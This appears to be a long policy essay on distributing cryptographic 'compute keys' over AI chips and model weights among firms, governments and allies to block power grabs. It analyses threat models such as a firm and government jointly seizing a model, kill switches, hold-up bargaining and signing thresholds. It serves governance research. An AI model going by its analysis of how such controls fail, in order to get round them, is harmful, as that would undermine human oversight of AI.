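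Anthropic was able to refuse and keep its two restrictions, though doing so harmed the company considerably. Its refusal couldn't keep AI from the Pentagon, because the Pentagon had another supplier.

### Eighteen days without two models

The government's other dispute with Anthropic that year was about stopping the use of AI. On 12 June, the company received an export control directive covering its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company had to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, it disabled both models for all customers.

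The government was apparently worried about a way to bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding but obeyed it, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*. The company also said that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review.

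The American government already has something close to a stop key for commercial models. It needs no special hardware, because the company obeys a shutdown order. That obedience is much weaker evidence that the government could make a company run something, since a few administrators can switch a model off, while a large secret project needs many willing engineers.

The order matters more for foreign keyholders. A foreign government asked to approve a workload would want its own engineers to examine the model first, and another order like this one could shut them out in an evening because they are foreign nationals. Any agreement that gives an allied state a key should therefore guarantee its inspectors access to the model, and let the state refuse to sign whenever they lose that access.

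Allied governments would also be customers. CNA's *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced AI models, Axios reports* relays a report that the restrictions applied to foreign governments and companies as well as individuals, though Reuters could not immediately verify it. An ally whose hospitals and ministries run on American models would have to consider what it might lose by refusing to sign.

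### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of voluntary checks that the companies promise: internal controls on their models, an internal team to test those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the message to the companies as pressing ahead and policing themselves.

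The companies have begun to implement the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December they agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year. They aim to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027.

All four layers check whether the companies' models behave, not what the government asks the companies to do with them. The company hires the auditor, the committee belongs to the company's board, and the government could classify a joint project that an auditor found alarming. An auditor who resigned in protest might still alert the public, but the accord otherwise adds little protection against a company and government acting together, though nobody proposed it for that purpose.

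It also leaves companies about as able to refuse as they were before. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, so a company could presumably walk away. But the government has other ways to apply pressure. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, is investigating several leading AI companies and is also a vice chair of the administration's AI task force. Nobody has shown that he uses one job to influence the other, but a company deciding whether to refuse an official request would still have to consider both roles.

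### AT&T and the signature that changed hands

Willing cooperation leaves less of a public record, so the best cases are older. In October 2001 President George W. Bush authorized the National Security Agency (NSA) to collect some communications without the warrants that a 1978 law required. AT&T began helping within days. In documents that the *New York Times* and ProPublica published in 2015, the NSA praised the company's "extreme willingness to help."

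The company and the executive began the program almost alone, then gained the approval of other institutions. At first, the presiding judge was the only member of the surveillance court who knew about it. A few congressional leaders received briefings that they could not discuss with colleagues or staff. Between 2004 and 2007 the court issued orders authorizing successive parts of the program. In 2008 Congress gave the telephone companies retroactive immunity, and the courts then dismissed the customers' lawsuits against them. By then the executive, the company, the legislature and the judiciary had all consented in some form, without anything like a self-coup.

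In March 2004 the acting attorney general, James Comey, refused to certify that the program was lawful. Bush renewed it anyway, with the White House counsel signing in the attorney general's place. The Senate Intelligence Committee later reported that the letters sent to the companies for that period cited the counsel's opinion instead of the attorney general's. Comey and other officials prepared to resign, and Bush then agreed to changes.

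A chip that accepted only the attorney general's key would have rejected the counsel's signature. Cryptographic consent has this advantage over a letter, which a company's lawyers can decide is good enough. But the chip would have helped only if the White House could not reach the attorney general's key.

Disclosure came late. Mark Klein, an AT&T technician in San Francisco, worked out that equipment in his building was copying internet traffic into a locked room, and he gave documents to a civil liberties group in early 2006. Another company, Qwest, had refused to hand over call records without legal process, according to its former chief executive's lawyer. That protected Qwest's customers but didn't stop the program, because the NSA could still get records from other companies.

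A foreign keyholder might not have helped either. Britain's signals intelligence agency works closely with the NSA and benefits from the intelligence the NSA collects, so a British keyholder could easily have signed.

### Crypto AG and the neutral supplier

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries, many of which trusted it because Switzerland was neutral. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company through a foundation in Liechtenstein. They arranged for many of its machines to use ciphers that American and German codebreakers could read. The BND sold its share in 1993, and the CIA remained an owner until 2018. The public learned the full story in February 2020 from the *Washington Post* and two broadcasters, Germany's ZDF and Switzerland's SRF.

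Most of the staff didn't know about the arrangement. The company dismissed one engineer in the 1970s after he fixed weaknesses in machines that Syria was using. In 1992 Iran arrested a salesman, Hans Bühler, and held him for nine months over an arrangement nobody had told him about. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found in 2020 that Switzerland's intelligence service had known about it since 1993.

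Crypto AG is the clearest known case of a company and governments colluding for decades while the company appeared independent. A compute-key scheme could fail in the same way if an apparently neutral company made the locks or ran the signing service. A registered address in Zug or Singapore doesn't prove who owns a company or gives it orders. Keyholders would do better to examine the lock's design themselves and test randomly chosen chips. Crypto AG's customers couldn't or didn't make comparable checks.

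The partnership also shows that allied governments may not check each other. The United States and West Germany had different interests and sometimes argued about the operation, but they ran it together for 23 years, and their targets included other NATO members.

### MacAskill's nine founders

The most concrete proposal for dividing control between the United States and its allies is the philosopher William MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, January 2026). MacAskill defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Under his proposal, several democracies would build AGI together and agree not to train frontier models outside the project, which would hire one or more companies to do the work. One of his main aims is to prevent any single country from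 controlling what comes next.

MacAskill suggests nine founding members. Five are the countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to making advanced chips. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes and half of the project's data centers. He adds two protections in case the United States tries to take over. The founders would each hold part of the encrypted model weights, "if technically feasible," and two thirds of them would have to agree to decryption. The data centers would also have kill switches accessible to the leaders of every founding state.

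Two thirds of nine is six, so any six founders can decrypt the weights and any four can prevent it by refusing. The United States has one vote in nine here and can do neither alone. It has much more power in the project's other decisions:

| Decision | Whose agreement it takes | Can the US decide alone? | Can the US block it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decrypt the weights | Six of nine founders | No | No |
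| Ordinary decisions | A majority of votes | Yes | Yes |
| Major decisions | Two thirds of votes and six of nine founders | No | Yes |
| Shut down a data center | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

Under MacAskill's draft treaty, the United States can block every major decision, including amending or enforcing the treaty, because all the other members together have at most 48 percent of the votes. If the American government broke the agreement, it could therefore veto the response. Decisions not listed as major need only a simple majority. The list doesn't include choosing who guards the buildings or maintains the key hardware, so the United States could apparently make those choices by itself.

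The draft treaty is also weaker than the proposal it accompanies, because it omits the kill switches, the divided weights and the requirement that six founders agree to major decisions. Without that requirement, the American share could be nearly enough on its own to pass such decisions. Companies may buy equity from the 23 percent set aside for later members, but they get no votes. If they bought 22 of those 23 points, and the rules counted only equity that carries votes, the United States would have 52 of 78 votes, exactly two thirds. MacAskill presents the note as work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong, so these gaps should be fixed but don't justify dismissing it.

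The founders also need a rule for how many of them must agree to use the kill switches. If each founder can use them alone, New Zealand can shut down the whole project, and so can anyone who steals New Zealand's access. If all nine must agree, the United States can prevent a shutdown by refusing. Requiring any four founders to agree would match the rule for the weights. Even then, the host could block the command by cutting a site's outside connections before it arrived.

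### After six founders have said yes

The arrangement is more vulnerable once the founders have agreed to decrypt a model. Suppose six of them approve its use for medical research, and the project loads it into data centers in Texas. The American government then takes over the buildings with the contractor's help. Nobody needs the founders' consent again, because they have already given it. If the contractor's engineers can reach an unencrypted copy of the weights, they can move it to other American chips that have no kill switch. Those chips would be available because MacAskill restricts frontier training outside the project but not the ownership of chips.

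Training makes this worse because a run continuously produces new weights, which have to exist somewhere in usable form before anyone can encrypt and divide them. If the run happens in the United States, the first unencrypted copy may be there too.

Renewed consent would close part of this gap. The chips' licences would expire unless six founders signed again, and the weights would stay inside enclaves that also needed a fresh key for each period. How much this helps depends on what the founders control:

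| What the founders must renew | On the day of the takeover | After the licence expires |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; they approved decryption once | The model runs | The model runs |
| Licences for the project's chips | The model runs | The project's chips stop, but a plain copy runs on other chips |
| Keys to enclaves that hold the only usable weights | The model runs | The model stops unless someone extracted a plain copy |
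| Both, with licences on all frontier chips in the country | The model runs | The model stops, as long as the locks hold |

One-time consent requires the American government to win over five allies once, while weekly licences require it to do so every week. An ally that signed because of a false description can then refuse after learning the truth. But the government can also repeat its threats every week, and an ally that has refused several times may eventually give in.

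MacAskill's division of the data centers would help even without renewal. If the other founders had decrypted the model too, they could run it independently on their half of the computing power. The firm and its government would then lack the exclusive access that makes a power grab easiest. This assumes the other founders can operate their sites without the American contractor's staff and software updates.

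### Would the United States agree, and would its allies refuse?

The most obvious objection is that the United States wouldn't join. Hegseth objected to a veto that consisted of two clauses in a contract with an American company, and he would presumably object more strongly to a German or Dutch veto. MacAskill answers that allies could offer to share costs, talent and chip supplies, and could also threaten to withhold the machines that chipmaking depends on. He admits that many of these threats look far-fetched today, but thinks governments would behave differently if they believed AGI was close.

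Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes a precedent for the voting arrangement. The United States and its allies founded Intelsat, a joint satellite communications organization, in 1964. The United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes, but important decisions needed its votes plus another 12.5 percent, so it had to persuade at least some Europeans. For some of these decisions, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days without agreement, which kept the Europeans from blocking them forever. In 1973 new agreements capped the American share at 40 percent.

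Intelsat shows that a leading country will sometimes accept limits on a technology it could build alone. It is weaker evidence about military power, because armed forces set up their own satellite systems. A government could accept limits on Intelsat without giving foreigners a say over its defense. Advanced AI would be harder to separate into civilian and military systems, since the same model may do office work and plan military operations.

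Speed is another problem. Suppose each founder independently misses 10 percent of its signing deadlines. At least four would miss the same deadline about 0.8 percent of the time, so a project with weekly licences would have a 35 percent chance of at least one failed renewal each year. Allowing spare days for signing would prevent most of the resulting stoppages. It wouldn't help founders resolve a real disagreement faster, and MacAskill himself lists bureaucracy and falling behind competitors among the main dangers of an international project.

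The hardest objection is that the allies may not be independent of the United States. All eight have close security ties to it, and several host American troops. If the four other Five Eyes countries followed Washington's lead, the United States would control five of the nine keys and need only one more.

Suppose, for illustration, that each ally has a 30 percent chance of giving in to improper American pressure. If the eight decide independently, the chance that at least five give in is about 6 percent. If Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand always decide together, it rises to 23 percent. A designer worried about this could require signatures from two groups, for example at least two of the four Five Eyes allies and at least three of the four chipmaking countries. But three refusals in the first group or two in the second would then block a licence.

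The chipmaking countries have leverage of their own, but it works slowly. The Netherlands can stop supplying new machines, which would reduce chip production in later years but would not affect the chips already in Texas.

### Several firms or several states

Some people would rather rely on competition between AI companies than on foreign-held keys. If five companies have similar models, none has capabilities the others can't match. A single international project removes that protection, and MacAskill counts the risk of concentrating power among his main hesitations about his own plan.

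Competition works well against one company's leaders but less well against a government looking for a partner, because the government needs only one. If each of five companies independently has an 80 percent chance of refusing an improper request, the chance that at least one accepts is 67 percent, compared with 20 percent with only one company. The Pentagon's quick deal with OpenAI and the NSA's success without Qwest both show how easily a customer can find another supplier, although neither case involved a request to help seize power.

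The remaining companies could still expose the plot, or use their own models to help the courts and the opposition resist it. But the same police could act against all of them, and in June 2026 Anthropic disabled two models within hours of receiving a letter. Foreign keyholders are harder to silence, and they can stop locked chips no matter which company owns them.

A country could have both protections by keeping several companies and requiring foreign signatures for the largest workloads of each. But foreign states could then stall a whole industry instead of one project. Companies based in different countries would have less need for foreign signatures, since no single government can give orders to all of them. However, most of the leading companies outside China are American.

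## What a keyholder can demand in return for consent

A foreign state that can switch off another country's AI industry might use that power to stop a coup, or to get a tariff cut. The second use is called hold-up, and economists and political scientists had explained how it works long before anyone proposed compute keys.

### How an investment becomes a hostage

*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) explains hold-up with a printing press. A publisher agrees to pay a printer $5,500 a day, which just covers $4,000 for the press and $1,500 to operate it. Once the printer has installed the press, the best offer from any other publisher is $3,500. The original publisher can then break the agreement and threaten to leave unless the printer accepts slightly more than $3,500, saving itself almost $2,000 a day. The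 printer will probably accept, because the lower price still covers the operating costs and nobody else will pay more.

The economist Oliver Williamson called this change the "fundamental transformation." Before investing, a business can choose among many partners, but afterwards it depends on one. A company that hasn't yet bought locked chips can reject a greedy keyholder's terms, but it has much less choice once it has built a data center that needs that keyholder's signature.

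The usual remedies for hold-up are a detailed long-term contract or a merger. No contract can anticipate everything a keyholder might demand. In a merger, the company or its government would take over the keyholder, which would end the hold-up but also remove the protection against a power grab.

In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis defines a veto player as anyone whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. The more veto players there are, and the further apart their views, the fewer changes they will all accept. In a legislature, deadlock usually leaves existing laws in force, but when chips run on expiring licences, deadlock among the keyholders stops the chips. A keyholder who refuses to sign therefore threatens to take away something the operator already has.

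### The price of a month's stoppage

Suppose one keyholder can block a licence alone. A month's stoppage would cost the data center's operator $300 million and the keyholder, which uses some of the AI services, $20 million. An agreement would therefore save them $320 million in total. If they split that saving equally, a common assumption in bargaining theory, each gains $160 million. The keyholder already gains $20 million by avoiding its own loss, so the operator pays it the other $140 million.

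The general formula, when the operator has more to lose, is:

payment = (operator's loss − keyholder's loss) ÷ 2

The keyholder may want a trade concession or diplomatic favor of equal value instead of cash. An operator facing a deadline will probably have to give up more than it would in an equal split.

If the chips instead revert to a fallback ruleset that preserves 80 percent of their value to the operator, the stoppage costs the operator only $60 million and the payment falls to $20 million. A usurper can use the fallback too, so it should block work that matters far more to a usurper than to ordinary customers, if a designer can find such work and a chip can recognize it.

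Choosing a keyholder that would suffer more from a stoppage also reduces what it can demand in return for consent. However, a keyholder that would lose too much by stopping an honest operator would find it hard to stop a usurper too.

| Situation | Operator's loss | Keyholder's loss | Payment | Effect on a usurper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fallback | $300 million | $20 million | $140 million | Loses all use of the chips |
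| Fallback ruleset | $60 million | $20 million | $20 million | Keeps whatever the fallback permits |
| Keyholder depends on the chips | $300 million | $200 million | $50 million | More likely to get the signature |

The operator pays more in total when more keyholders can each veto alone. With two such keyholders and an equal three-way split, it pays each about $93 million, or $187 million altogether. Eight would receive about $249 million between them, most of what the operator would lose in a stoppage.

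### When the rules inside the chips expire

Aarne and Petrie consider this problem for chips whose rules need the approval of several major states. If every approver must sign new rules, no state can rewrite them for its own political ends. But the rules will be only as strict as the most risk-tolerant approver allows, and adding approvers makes agreement slower. Smaller states could act as a bloc with one vote.

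Under supermajority voting, no keyholder could veto a decision alone, but the winning side could slow down the type of chip an outvoted state uses, or pressure that state to share its technology. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto for this reason.

In the basic design, rules expire so that everyone has to install the latest version. The earliest versions might last only a month, while engineers are still finding bugs. If the approvers can't agree on a replacement in time, all the chips lock. In the worst case, a state secretly unlocks its own chips and then refuses to sign any replacement, so only its rivals' chips lock.

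In the bargaining example, a stoppage also cost the keyholder money, which limited what it could demand. But a state that has escaped its own limits gains from a stoppage. If it values a month's lead at $400 million and a month's stoppage would cost its rivals $300 million, they can't offer it enough to sign.

Aarne and Petrie also model when a state would break such an agreement. They set the value of cooperating at 1. Cheating is tempting if U × (1 − p) × q is greater than 1, where U is the value of winning an AI race, p is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and q is the cheater's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. With U at 1.5 and p at 10 percent, a state would need a better than 74 percent chance of winning for cheating to make sense. Disabling its rivals' chips could well give it that chance. They value losing the race no higher than catastrophe, which understates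 the temptation to cheat when the risk of catastrophe is low.

The basic design reduces this danger by letting a majority of approvers extend the existing rules, though with only three approvers, any two can still threaten the third. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips report which rules they are running, to catch a state that secretly extends rules the others have replaced. But a state could claim that the chips it failed to report on were lost in transit. They also suggest using signing devices that number every signature, so that an approver can't secretly sign two conflicting versions.

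The proposed fallback ruleset would allow any computation on small clusters with slow connections. It could also permanently allow models that the approvers once judged safe, which the proposal compares to a bill of rights. A hospital could then keep running an approved model during a diplomatic dispute, but nobody could later withdraw the permission from a new dictator.

A related idea is a ratchet that only lets the rules become more permissive. Approvers would have less to bargain with, because users could keep the old rules if talks failed. But approvers could never add a restriction after discovering how someone might use the chips to seize power.

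### Ukraine's warheads, 1991 to 1994

When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads. Moscow kept the means to launch them, but nobody could peacefully remove them without Ukraine's cooperation.

In May 1992, Ukraine promised to become a non-nuclear state. It then spent more than a year asking for security guarantees and compensation. In November 1993, its parliament ratified the START arms reduction treaty with 13 conditions and accepted the elimination of only 42 percent of the warheads on its territory.

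The main bargain came in January 1994, when Ukraine agreed to send all the warheads to Russia. In return, Russia would supply fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations, and the United States promised at least $175 million to help with dismantling. That December, in the Budapest Memorandum, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders. The last warheads left in 1996, and Ukraine received the fuel. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

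Ukraine's demands for compensation for the uranium and assurances about security were closely related to giving up the weapons, so it seems unfair to call them hold-up, even if American officials found the delay frustrating. Ukraine's weakness was that it could give up the warheads only once, while the promises it received had to last for decades. A keyholder who signs a renewable licence is in a better position than one who gives up its key for a promise, because it can refuse the next renewal if the other side breaks its word.

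### Hungary's vetoes

The European Union's 27 governments generally have to agree unanimously on foreign policy, so any one of them can veto a decision. Michal Ovádek, a political scientist at University College London, has counted 48 vetoes, including 21 by Hungary and seven by Poland, according to Euronews (2026). The count understates the disagreement because a government can stay quiet if it expects another to veto a measure, as Ovádek explains in *Tracking EU Member States' Vetoes*. It also omits veto threats that won concessions.

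In December 2023 Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, threatened to block membership talks with Ukraine. Just before the summit, the European Commission released about €10 billion that it had frozen over concerns about the rule of law in Hungary. Orbán then left the room for coffee while the other leaders approved the talks. The Commission says it released the money because Hungary had reformed its courts. The European Parliament says the Commission gave in to Orbán, and sued it. In February 2026 an adviser to the EU's top court recommended annulling the release, according to Adevărul's *Ungaria riscă să returneze 10 miliarde de euro către UE*, though such advice doesn't bind the court. FIIA, a Finnish foreign policy institute, instead presents the coffee break as a case where forceful pressure from other governments worked. Both the money and the pressure may have mattered.

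In December 2025 Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic agreed not to block a €90 billion EU loan to Ukraine, on condition that they wouldn't have to pay for it. The other 24 countries will pay about €3 billion a year in interest, according to LiFO's *Η ΕΕ ενέκρινε το δάνειο ύψους 90 δισ. ευρώ στην Ουκρανία* (2026). But borrowing against the EU budget needed another unanimous decision. On 20 February 2026 Hungary refused its consent, as The Irish Times' *Hungary blocks €90bn EU loan to Ukraine days before war anniversary* (2026) reports, even though Ukraine risked financial collapse within months.

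Orbán wanted Russian oil to flow again through a damaged pipeline across Ukraine. The Commission offered money for repairs, and Ukraine accused the EU of "blackmail" for urging it to hurry, according to RFE/RL's *EU Gives Preliminary Approval For Major Ukraine Aid Package*. AP reports that the EU approved the loan on 23 April, once oil was flowing again. Orbán's election defeat on 12 April may also have made a settlement easier. Still, Hungary got an exemption at one stage of the loan and the oil it wanted at the next.

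The bargaining continued after Orbán's defeat. In September, Hungary's new government tied its support for Ukraine's membership to laws on minority rights, according to Euronews' *Another Hungarian veto slows Ukraine's EU accession process* (2026). In November, several populist prime ministers wanted to opt out of a €45 billion loan to Ukraine, according to The Irish Times' *Viktor Orbán may be gone, but Europe's Ukraine funding headache remains* (2026).

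The EU could avoid some of these disputes by voting less often. BiEPAG's *How to Overcome the Veto?* points out that the treaties don't require unanimity at the intermediate stages of membership talks. Governments added those vetoes in the negotiating terms for each candidate.

Removing a veto from the treaties is harder, because every government has to agree. The treaties contain clauses for switching some decisions to majority voting, but nobody has ever used them, because using them also requires unanimity, according to E15's *Už žádný další Orbán. Brusel chce kvůli potížistům osekat právo veta*. The founders of a compute-key scheme should therefore decide how to deal with keyholders who withhold consent to win concessions before they issue the keys.

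### One deputy in the Polish parliament

From 1652, a single deputy could end a session of the Polish-Lithuanian parliament, the Sejm, by objecting. Using this power, called the liberum veto, also cancelled everything the session had already passed. About a third of the sessions between 1573 and 1763 produced no laws. During the thirty-year reign of Augustus III, only one session passed any.

A foreign ambassador who wanted to stop a tax or a larger army could do so cheaply by bribing a single deputy. Polish magnates also blocked measures through deputies who depended on them. The Sejm could avoid the veto by meeting as a "confederation," which decided by majority, but Russia and Prussia worked to preserve the veto because a weak neighbor suited them. Poland abolished it in the constitution of 3 May 1791. Russia invaded the next year, and by 1795 Poland's neighbors had divided up the whole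 country. The veto was one cause of Poland's weakness, but not the only one.

The same arithmetic applies to keys. Suppose each of nine keyholders has an independent 5 percent chance of accepting a bribe to refuse consent. If one refusal blocks a licence, a briber has a 37 percent chance of finding a keyholder who will accept. If blocking takes two refusals, the chance of finding enough keyholders is about 7 percent.

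### Remedies and whom they help

The simplest remedies weaken the power to refuse, so each makes some power grab easier.

| Remedy | What it does about hold-up | Power grab it makes easier |
|---|---|---|
| No sole veto | A keyholder needs a partner to block | Self-coup, or a firm and its government together, because fewer foreign keyholders must give in |
| Stated grounds for refusal | Exposes or forbids unrelated demands | A plot by a firm's leaders that a keyholder suspects but can't prove |
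| Deadline, after which silence counts as consent | Prevents endless delay | Armed seizure, because soldiers can detain keyholders and wait |
| Separate keys for new and continuing uses | A refusal can't stop work already under way | Self-coup that uses models already approved |

#### No sole veto

If a licence needs two of three foreign signatures, a keyholder who demands a favor may get nothing, because the other two can sign instead. But two keyholders can still block the licence by refusing together. In the bargaining example, those two would lose $40 million between them in a stoppage and could extract $130 million in return for signing.

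Requiring only two of three signatures also weakens the protection. Suppose each of three foreign keyholders has an independent 30 percent chance of giving in to a usurper. If all three must sign, the usurper succeeds about 3 percent of the time. If any two are enough, that rises to about 22 percent.

#### Stated grounds

In September 2026, eleven EU governments called for an end to linking foreign policy to unrelated issues, according to Babel's *11 країн Євросоюзу закликали відмовитися від вето у рішеннях*. They also wanted governments to give serious reasons for blocking a move to majority voting. Opponents of reform replied that small countries need their vetoes to protect their interests.

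Some objections are easy to classify. Belgium opposed using frozen Russian assets to fund Ukraine because most of the assets were in Belgium, so its objection was about the measure itself. Orbán's demand over the pipeline had little to do with the loan. Hungary's newer demand, about minority rights, is harder to classify because those rights are relevant to EU membership. According to Euronews (2026), the EU has no formal safeguard for distinguishing a legitimate veto from one used as leverage.

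Somebody in a compute-key scheme would have to make that decision. If a domestic court can overrule a refusal, a head of government who has captured the court can use it to overrule the keyholders. It would be safer to require keyholders to explain a refusal publicly, but let the refusal stand whatever their reasons. An ally that refused in order to win a tariff cut would face some embarrassment, while one that suspected a secret loyalty could still refuse. But if the request were classified, giving reasons publicly might be illegal.

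#### Deadlines

Counting silence as consent would reward soldiers who arrest keyholders or cut their communications. A better rule would let one keyholder's refusal block a licence for, say, 30 days, after which the block would lapse unless another keyholder supported it. This would give the objector time to persuade others, though a patient foreign invader could wait out the 30 days.

Another way to overcome a refusal is to declare the keyholder ineligible to vote. In 2024 Hungary abstained on rules for using the profits from frozen Russian assets. A committee then decided that this abstention barred Hungary from voting on how to spend the first of those profits, according to *EU Court has dismissed claim by previous Hungarian government*. Hungary sued, but in September 2026 the EU court dismissed the case as outside its jurisdiction, without deciding whether the procedure was legal. A usurper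 could use a similar power to exclude any keyholder who was about to refuse.

#### Separate keys

The EU has also treated continuing a measure differently from adopting a new one. It used an emergency treaty article to extend its freeze on Russian assets by majority vote, according to The Public's *EU seeks to circumvent national vetoes*. No single government could then end the freeze by refusing to renew it.

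A compute-key scheme could likewise require broad consent for a new training run but fewer signatures to keep existing services running. The drawback, as with letting a majority extend chip rules, is that the existing services may already be enough for a self-coup, unless the smaller group can authorize only a limited number of copies of a model.

People would then argue about which rule applied. The Irish Times' *Momentum for EU action over Israeli settlements gets bogged down* (2026) describes how a proposed ban on trade with Israeli settlements stalled in July 2026 over whether it was a trade measure, which needs only a qualified majority, or a foreign policy measure, which needs unanimity. A company's leaders could similarly describe the training of a secretly loyal model as a routine update. To limit such arguments, the rule could count any training run above a fixed amount of computation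 as new, whatever the company calls it.

### When leverage is the purpose

Some people would want keyholders to bargain hard. Aarne and Petrie say one could embrace the veto because AI development would then need the consent of every major stakeholder. They say this requirement might be justified if AI development puts everyone at risk. They also note that a group of states could use its ability to withhold an extension to help secure stronger safety measures or a fairer share of the benefits.

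This argument is serious, particularly for countries without frontier companies. In MacAskill's proposal, the United States can block every major decision, so its partners may need a credible threat to stop the chips to get what the United States promised them. An ally also uses leverage when it refuses to renew a company's licence until it can inspect a dangerous model, and few people outside the company would object.

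The best time to negotiate a share of the benefits is before anyone builds the data center, when the operator can still walk away. The keyholders can then refuse renewal if the operator breaks its promise. This makes the agreement enforceable without encouraging the keyholders to make new demands every month, though the parties may still disagree about whether someone has broken it.

Trading signatures for unrelated favors is riskier, even when the favors go to a poor country that deserves them. A head of government who has just seized power can offer trade deals, weapons and debt relief, and a keyholder used to trading its consent may accept.

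## Comparing candidate sets of keyholders against every threat

A rule for combining keys should keep each threat from getting enough signatures and let honest requests through nearly every time. Both are easy to calculate for the nine-key example, which has two company officers (F1, F2), the executive (E), the legislature's appointee (L), a court (J), two allied states (A1, A2), an international body (I) and a citizen panel (C).

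### Six rules for the same nine keys

Suppose each keyholder is available and willing to sign an honest request 95 percent of the time, independently of the others. This figure is illustrative, because nobody has run such a scheme. The three-group rule, last in the table, requires signatures from one of F1 and F2, two of E, L and J, and two of A1, A2, I and C.

| Rule | Insider (F1) | Firm's leaders (F1, F2) | Executive with the firm (F1, F2, E) | Full domestic capture (F1, F2, E, L, J, C) | Foreign bloc (A1, A2, I) | Honest request gets consent |
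|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both company officers | Stopped | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Stopped | 90.3% |
| Both officers and the executive | Stopped | Stopped | Succeeds | Succeeds | Stopped | 85.7% |
| 5 of 9 | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Succeeds | Stopped | 99.997% |
| 7 of 9 | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | 99.2% |
| All nine | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | 63.0% |
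| Three-group | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | 99.0% |

The two rules that rely on the company and the executive fail once those parties act together, and they also hold up honest work fairly often because nobody can stand in for a missing signer. The 5-of-9 rule almost never holds up honest work, but full domestic capture gives one actor six keys, which is enough to meet it. Requiring all nine keys would block more than a third of honest requests, so the realistic choices are 7 of 9 and the three-group rule.

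The figure for 7 of 9 is the sum of three cases:

- All nine sign: 0.95⁹ = 63.0%.
- Exactly eight sign: 9 × 0.05 × 0.95⁸ = 29.9%.
- Exactly seven sign: 36 × 0.05² × 0.95⁷ = 6.3%.

For the three-group rule, every group has to supply its signatures, so the chances multiply:

- At least one of F1 and F2: 1 − 0.05² = 99.75%.
- At least two of E, L and J: 0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05 = 99.28%.
- At least two of A1, A2, I and C: 1 − 0.05⁴ − 4 × 0.95 × 0.05³ = 99.95%.
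- All three groups: 0.9975 × 0.9928 × 0.9995 = 99.0%.

Under either rule, a weekly licence renewal would fail roughly once every two years, and a few spare days would usually be enough to fix it.

The three-group rule is much weaker than 7 of 9 against unrelated mistakes. If each keyholder has an independent one in ten chance of wrongly signing a dangerous request, the request gets through about once in 330,000 times under 7 of 9 and once in 3,600 under the three-group rule, because five signatures from the right groups are enough. 7 of 9 is therefore the better choice if the main worry is careless or individually corrupt keyholders, while the three-group rule becomes attractive if the worry is that keyholders will be compromised together.

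### What has happened to rules like these

Cryptocurrency networks have used multiparty signing for years with large sums at stake, and a 5-of-9 rule has already failed on one of them, Ronin, which was built for an online game. In 2022, any five of Ronin's nine keys could approve a withdrawal. Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) explains that Sky Mavis, the game's developer, controlled four of the keys, and a separate organization, Axie DAO, controlled a fifth. In November 2021, Axie DAO let Sky Mavis sign some transactions on its behalf to cope with heavy traffic. The arrangement ended a month later, but nobody withdrew the permission.

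In March 2022, attackers who had broken into Sky Mavis's systems used all five signatures to take 173,600 ether, worth over half a billion dollars. Nobody noticed for six days, until a user couldn't withdraw money. The FBI blamed hackers working for North Korea.

Ronin had traded safety for availability by setting the threshold at five, because some of the nine computers kept falling behind. Afterwards it raised the threshold to eight, which makes theft harder but lets any two keyholders freeze withdrawals.

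A rule that requires every keyholder can fail just as badly. The International Association for Cryptologic Research, a society of professional cryptographers, split the key for its 2025 election among three trustees and required all three to decrypt the result. *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) describes how one trustee lost his part and the association had to hold the election again. The next vote would need only two of the three trustees. That protects against a lost key but lets two trustees collude, which the original rule was meant to prevent. A compute-key scheme that needed all nine keys would be harder to recover than the election, because replacing a lost key would presumably need all nine signatures too.

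The closest published comparison of thresholds comes from Ethereum, a large blockchain. Many secondary networks that settle their transactions on Ethereum have a "security council," whose members can jointly override the network's software. Buterin (2025), in *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense*, compared a council that needs 4 of 7 members with one that needs 6 of 8. He assumed each member has an independent 10 percent chance of being "broken," in which case the member both signs wrong things and fails to sign right ones.

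| Council | Broken members can force a wrong decision | Broken members can block a right one |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| 6 of 8 | 0.002% | 3.8% |

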